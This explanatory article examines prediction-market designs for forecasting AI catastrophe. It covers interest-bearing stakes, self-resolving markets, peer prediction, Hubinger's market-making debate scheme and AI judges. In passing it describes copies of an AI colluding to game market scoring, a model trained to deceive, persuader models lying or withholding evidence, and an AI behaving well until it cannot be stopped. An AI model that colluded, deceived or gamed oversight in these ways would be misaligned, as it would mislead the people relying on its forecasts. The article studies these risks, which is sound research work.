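At 5% interest a year, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 1/1.05¹⁰, or 61 cents, today. A trader who gives an event a 60% chance will therefore pay at most 0.60 × 0.61 = 37 cents for a Yes contract that settles in ten years. The same trader will pay at most 0.40 × 0.61 = 25 cents for a No contract, which is available at that price only if Yes costs at least 75 cents. If Yes costs between 37 and 75 cents, the trader does better to leave the money in the bank, and the sponsor learns little about what the trader believes.

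Delay can raise the price of a small risk, because betting against a rare event takes much more money than betting on it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens within a year costs 5 cents. One trader puts the chance at 7% and another at 3%. The first expects a 40% return from buying Yes. The second would have to pay 95 cents for a No contract they value at 97, a return of about 2%, which is less than the bank offers. Only the first trades, so the price rises. Maresca cites a 2012 model by Werner Antweiler and a 2013 analysis of 1,787 markets on Intrade. In both, long delays pulled prices towards 50%, which is upwards for a small risk.

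A sponsor can remove much of this distortion by paying interest on traders' stakes. If the ten-year contract paid $1.63 instead of $1, the trader who believes the probability is 60% would again pay up to 60 cents. In early 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% interest on open positions and Polymarket paid 4%.

Too few long contracts have settled since then to show whether this works, so Maresca tested it in 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders run by GPT-5.2. The event had a true chance of 5% or 95%, and each trader saw 200 random draws from that probability. The traders were told the event would resolve in four days or in two years, and their positions either earned interest or didn't. Over two years, money outside the market could earn 8% safely or an expected 20% with some risk.

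| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the final price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between the price and the traders' own beliefs (percentage points) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of traders' wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that. Antweiler's model, adapted to the experiment, had predicted an error of about 6 points. The effect on participation was much larger. Maresca suggests that the extra money could make long-running markets harder to manipulate, but the experiment didn't test this.

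The two-year wait existed only in the prompt, so no trader actually had to wait or worry that the exchange might close. Maresca also left out cautious traders because they had rarely traded in trial runs. Interest helps only if traders can spend their winnings.

### When nobody can collect

Honest traders will underprice a catastrophe that would make money useless. If a trader gives the catastrophe a 10% chance, but a dollar would be worth only a tenth as much to them afterwards, then by the formula for a trader with a stake in the event, they do best to report about 1%. If the catastrophe is human extinction, they do best to report zero. Offering a larger payout doesn't help, because the money would still be worthless.

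The track record would also be misleading, because every extinction contract that anyone lives to settle will settle as No, so a trader who always forecasts zero will look perfect. Delay may raise the price and the fact that a payout is useless after extinction may lower it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Traders could reverse the order of payment. Someone worried about a catastrophe takes $10 now and repays it with interest in ten years if the catastrophe hasn't happened. At 5% a year, an ordinary loan would cost $16.29 to repay. A borrower who gives the catastrophe a 10% chance would agree to repay up to $18.10, or 6.1% a year. The 10% risk adds only about one percentage point to the annual interest rate, and a lender might ask for that much just because the borrower could go bankrupt.

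### Nearer events as stand-ins

A sponsor could instead run a market on an event that settles soon and use conditional estimates to connect it to the catastrophe. Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if a serious incident happens in the next year and 1% if it doesn't. If the incident trades at 20 cents, the overall risk is

0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 1% = 1.8%.

If new evidence raises the incident's price to 40 cents, the overall risk rises to 2.6%.

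Next year's result can test only the 20% estimate. If the right figure after an incident is 15% instead of 5%, the overall risk is 3.8%, and the next year's events may not reveal the mistake. Conditional bets let traders disagree about the 5%, but those bets still settle in 2050. The sponsor can divide the path from incident to catastrophe into shorter steps, some of which settle sooner, but the last step always ends in the catastrophe.

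Small incidents may also be a poor stand-in for the larger danger. They would give little warning of an AI system that behaves well until people can no longer stop it, and a developer could fix the faults that cause reported incidents without reducing that danger.

Another possible stand-in is next year's price for the same contract. A trader who expects others to become more worried can buy now and sell in a year, without waiting until 2050. But the profit depends on what traders think next year, and they may be wrong too.

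### Paying for agreement with later traders

Peer prediction uses other people's reports in place of an outcome. In the original version, which Wang and Yu describe, Alice and Bob each report an observation. The sponsor uses Alice's report to calculate a forecast of Bob's, then pays Alice for the forecast's accuracy using a proper scoring rule. If Bob is honest, Alice does best to be honest too. The sponsor has to know in advance how Alice's and Bob's observations are related.

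Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a market on this idea. Traders take turns replacing a public probability, and after each report there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The last report, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who changed the probability from q_old to q_new receives

b[r log(q_new/q_old) + (1 − r) log((1 − q_new)/(1 − q_old))].

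This is the average amount an LMSR would pay if the event's true chance were r. With b = 100, a trader who raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.20 earns $4.40 if the last report is 0.20 and loses $3.70 if it is 0.10.

The last few traders get a flat fee instead, because a trader whose pay depended on the next report could gain by lying. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a trader who believes 0.49 reports 0.99, and the next trader, who knows almost nothing, trusts that report and repeats it. Against this second report, the liar scores −0.055 instead of the −0.693 that an honest report would have scored. If enough well-informed traders report between the liar and the last trader, the lie has little effect on the last report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, provided that traders share a common prior and hold information that is independent given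 the outcome.

There are other equilibria. In one, everyone repeats the same meaningless number, but only the first trader earns anything. A more dangerous variant of the market scores each trader against the report a fixed, even number of places later. Traders can then earn unlimited amounts by alternating between 0 and 1, and copies of one AI system might easily coordinate to do this.

Even without collusion, the market can reward a shared mistake. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% risk, but training has led every trader except C to believe the risk is 2%. The market probability starts at 10%, and the last report is 2%.

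| Trade | Payment based on the last report | Average payment if the real outcome settled the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A biased trader lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.02 | +$5.10 | −$25.40 |
| C raises it from 0.02 to 0.20 | −$15.30 | +$29.80 |

The biased trader gets paid for agreeing with the others, and C loses money for being right. If C expects this, C's best choice is to report 2% as well.

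*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of any market that settles on its own price, and calls it a bubble without fundamental value. Researchers once ran markets on whether scientific findings would replicate, and paid out on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The markets turned out to be right 75% of the time, but the paper discounts this apparent success because the traders had expected real results to settle their bets.

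Peer prediction has had some success with language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) reward a model's answer by how much it helps an "expert" model predict another model's answer. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive. Training it on this reward then restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert was about sixty times smaller.

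The method was less reliable when deception was common. In a test with four participants and a larger expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. The method was more reliable with a smaller expert. The scores also correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02). Forecasts of catastrophe may well be closer to the humanities, because nobody can check them step by step.

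### A human's final view in place of the outcome

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2020 to settle the question with a human's considered opinion. In *AI safety via market making*, two models train together on a question such as "Could M, without its safeguards, help a novice grow a dangerous virus?" One model, the predictor, forecasts the probability the human will give to "yes" at the end. The other, the persuader, offers an argument or evidence chosen to change the forecast as much as possible. The predictor then forecasts again, and they continue until the forecast stops moving. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

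The predictor's score has the same form as the payment in a self-resolving market, with the human's final probability as r. The persuader's reward is the size of the change it causes in the forecast. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.20. The persuader produces a transcript in which M gives correct advice, and the forecast rises to 0.70. The persuader then points out that the transcript skips two steps at which M usually fails, and the forecast falls to 0.40, which is also the human's final probability. Training teaches the predictor to start closer to 0.40 next time. An ideal predictor would anticipate every argument, so the persuader would get no reward. The developer could then discard the persuader and use the predictor alone.

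In this scheme, an honest predictor reports what it expects the human to conclude, even if it believes something else about M. If a false argument would permanently convince the human, the honest forecast includes that mistake. The scheme doesn't require the persuader to be honest.

Hubinger accepts that people may find some false arguments more convincing than true ones, and suggests cross-examination as a remedy. The persuader could question a copy of itself saved when it made an earlier argument, or inspect that copy's internal workings. Exposing a lie would shift the forecast substantially and earn the persuader a large reward. Cross-examination helps only if the persuader can find the lie and the human can understand the explanation.

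Both models also have to be myopic. A persuader that plans ahead might release its evidence in small pieces to earn more in total. Hubinger counts this requirement as an advantage because it should be easier to check whether a model plans beyond one step at all than exactly how far ahead it plans.

A reader raised a different objection in the comments, that the method requires more work from the human than a debate between two AI systems does. Suppose the human can add only two numbers at a time and the question is the sum of a thousand numbers. Two debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single addition in about ten steps, but the persuader would need about a thousand arguments. Hubinger replied that the persuader could quote the predictor's own answers for the two halves of the list, which leaves the human one addition to check. The reader answered that this works only if every question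 breaks down into simpler ones, because otherwise wrong answers can support each other in a circle. It is hard to see how a question about AI catastrophe would break down the way a sum does.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a version of the proposal with 16 language models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. Each model played both roles, with no human and no training. It gave an answer and a probability, argued against itself, and answered again, up to ten times or until its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first answer to the last, in percentage points.

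| Test | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, common sense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. The larger of OpenAI's two open models gained half a point on TruthfulQA and lost accuracy on the other four tests.

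These results provide little evidence about Hubinger's proposal. Comparing the last answer with the first can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of a second chance to think. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both roles took part in good faith, so they didn't test whether the method would reveal information a model was withholding. The method may still improve some models' answers with little extra computation.

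### Letting AI systems settle the contracts

If a sponsor asks hundreds of questions about incidents, AI judges would be much cheaper than human investigators, but they make more mistakes. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o settled 89.3% of a set of Polymarket questions correctly. Answers that people submitted to UMA, the system Polymarket uses to settle questions, were right 98.2% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would presumably do better.

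*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether several AI judges are more accurate than one. Three older models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, read the same search results and ruled on 1,189 Kalshi questions whose answers were known. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4%. When the models read each other's reasoning before a final vote, accuracy fell to 76.1%.

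The three models' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. If the errors had been independent, a simple majority would have been right about 91% of the time. One question asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models wrongly ruled No because no source said the bill had become law. A judge that required the same kind of explicit confirmation would miss any incident that M's developer never confirmed.

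Agreement among the models is still a useful signal. When all three agreed and were confident, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. Kota suggests automatically settling the questions on which all three confidently agree and sending the rest to people.

That policy would still have let through 12 wrong rulings in 563, and those errors could be expensive if the traders run on the same model as the judge. Suppose an incident has plainly happened and the contract trades at 95 cents, but one trader asks its own copy of the judge and learns that the ruling will be No. With b = 100, that trader can make $294 by selling until the price reaches 5 cents, while traders who investigated the incident properly and bought Yes lose money.

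Over many contracts, prices would come to reflect the judge's rulings instead of actual incidents. If M has a 30% chance of causing an incident and the judge recognises only half of such incidents, about 15% of these contracts pay out and the price settles at 15 cents, which implies half the real risk.

A sponsor that knows how often the judge errs can adjust the payments, a method Wang and Yu call surrogate scoring. In this example, where the judge misses half of all incidents and never reports a false one, the sponsor pays the usual score for "no incident" when the judge rules No. When the judge rules Yes, the sponsor pays twice the score for "incident" minus the score for "no incident". On average, each trader then receives what the sponsor would have paid if the judge were perfect. The sponsor has to measure the error rate on thoroughly investigated cases, and the method fails if the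 judge errs more often on some contracts than on others and traders can tell which.

A judge from a different developer would also help, but Kota's correlations suggest it would share some of the traders' errors. A safer design is to have people investigate a random 5% of the contracts after trading ends, cancel the rest, and multiply the payments on that 5% by twenty. Traders then have no reason to study the AI judge, because it doesn't settle any contracts. Their average reward is the same as if people had investigated every contract, but each trader's winnings vary far more, and the sponsor must be able to cover losses twenty times as large on each contract selected.
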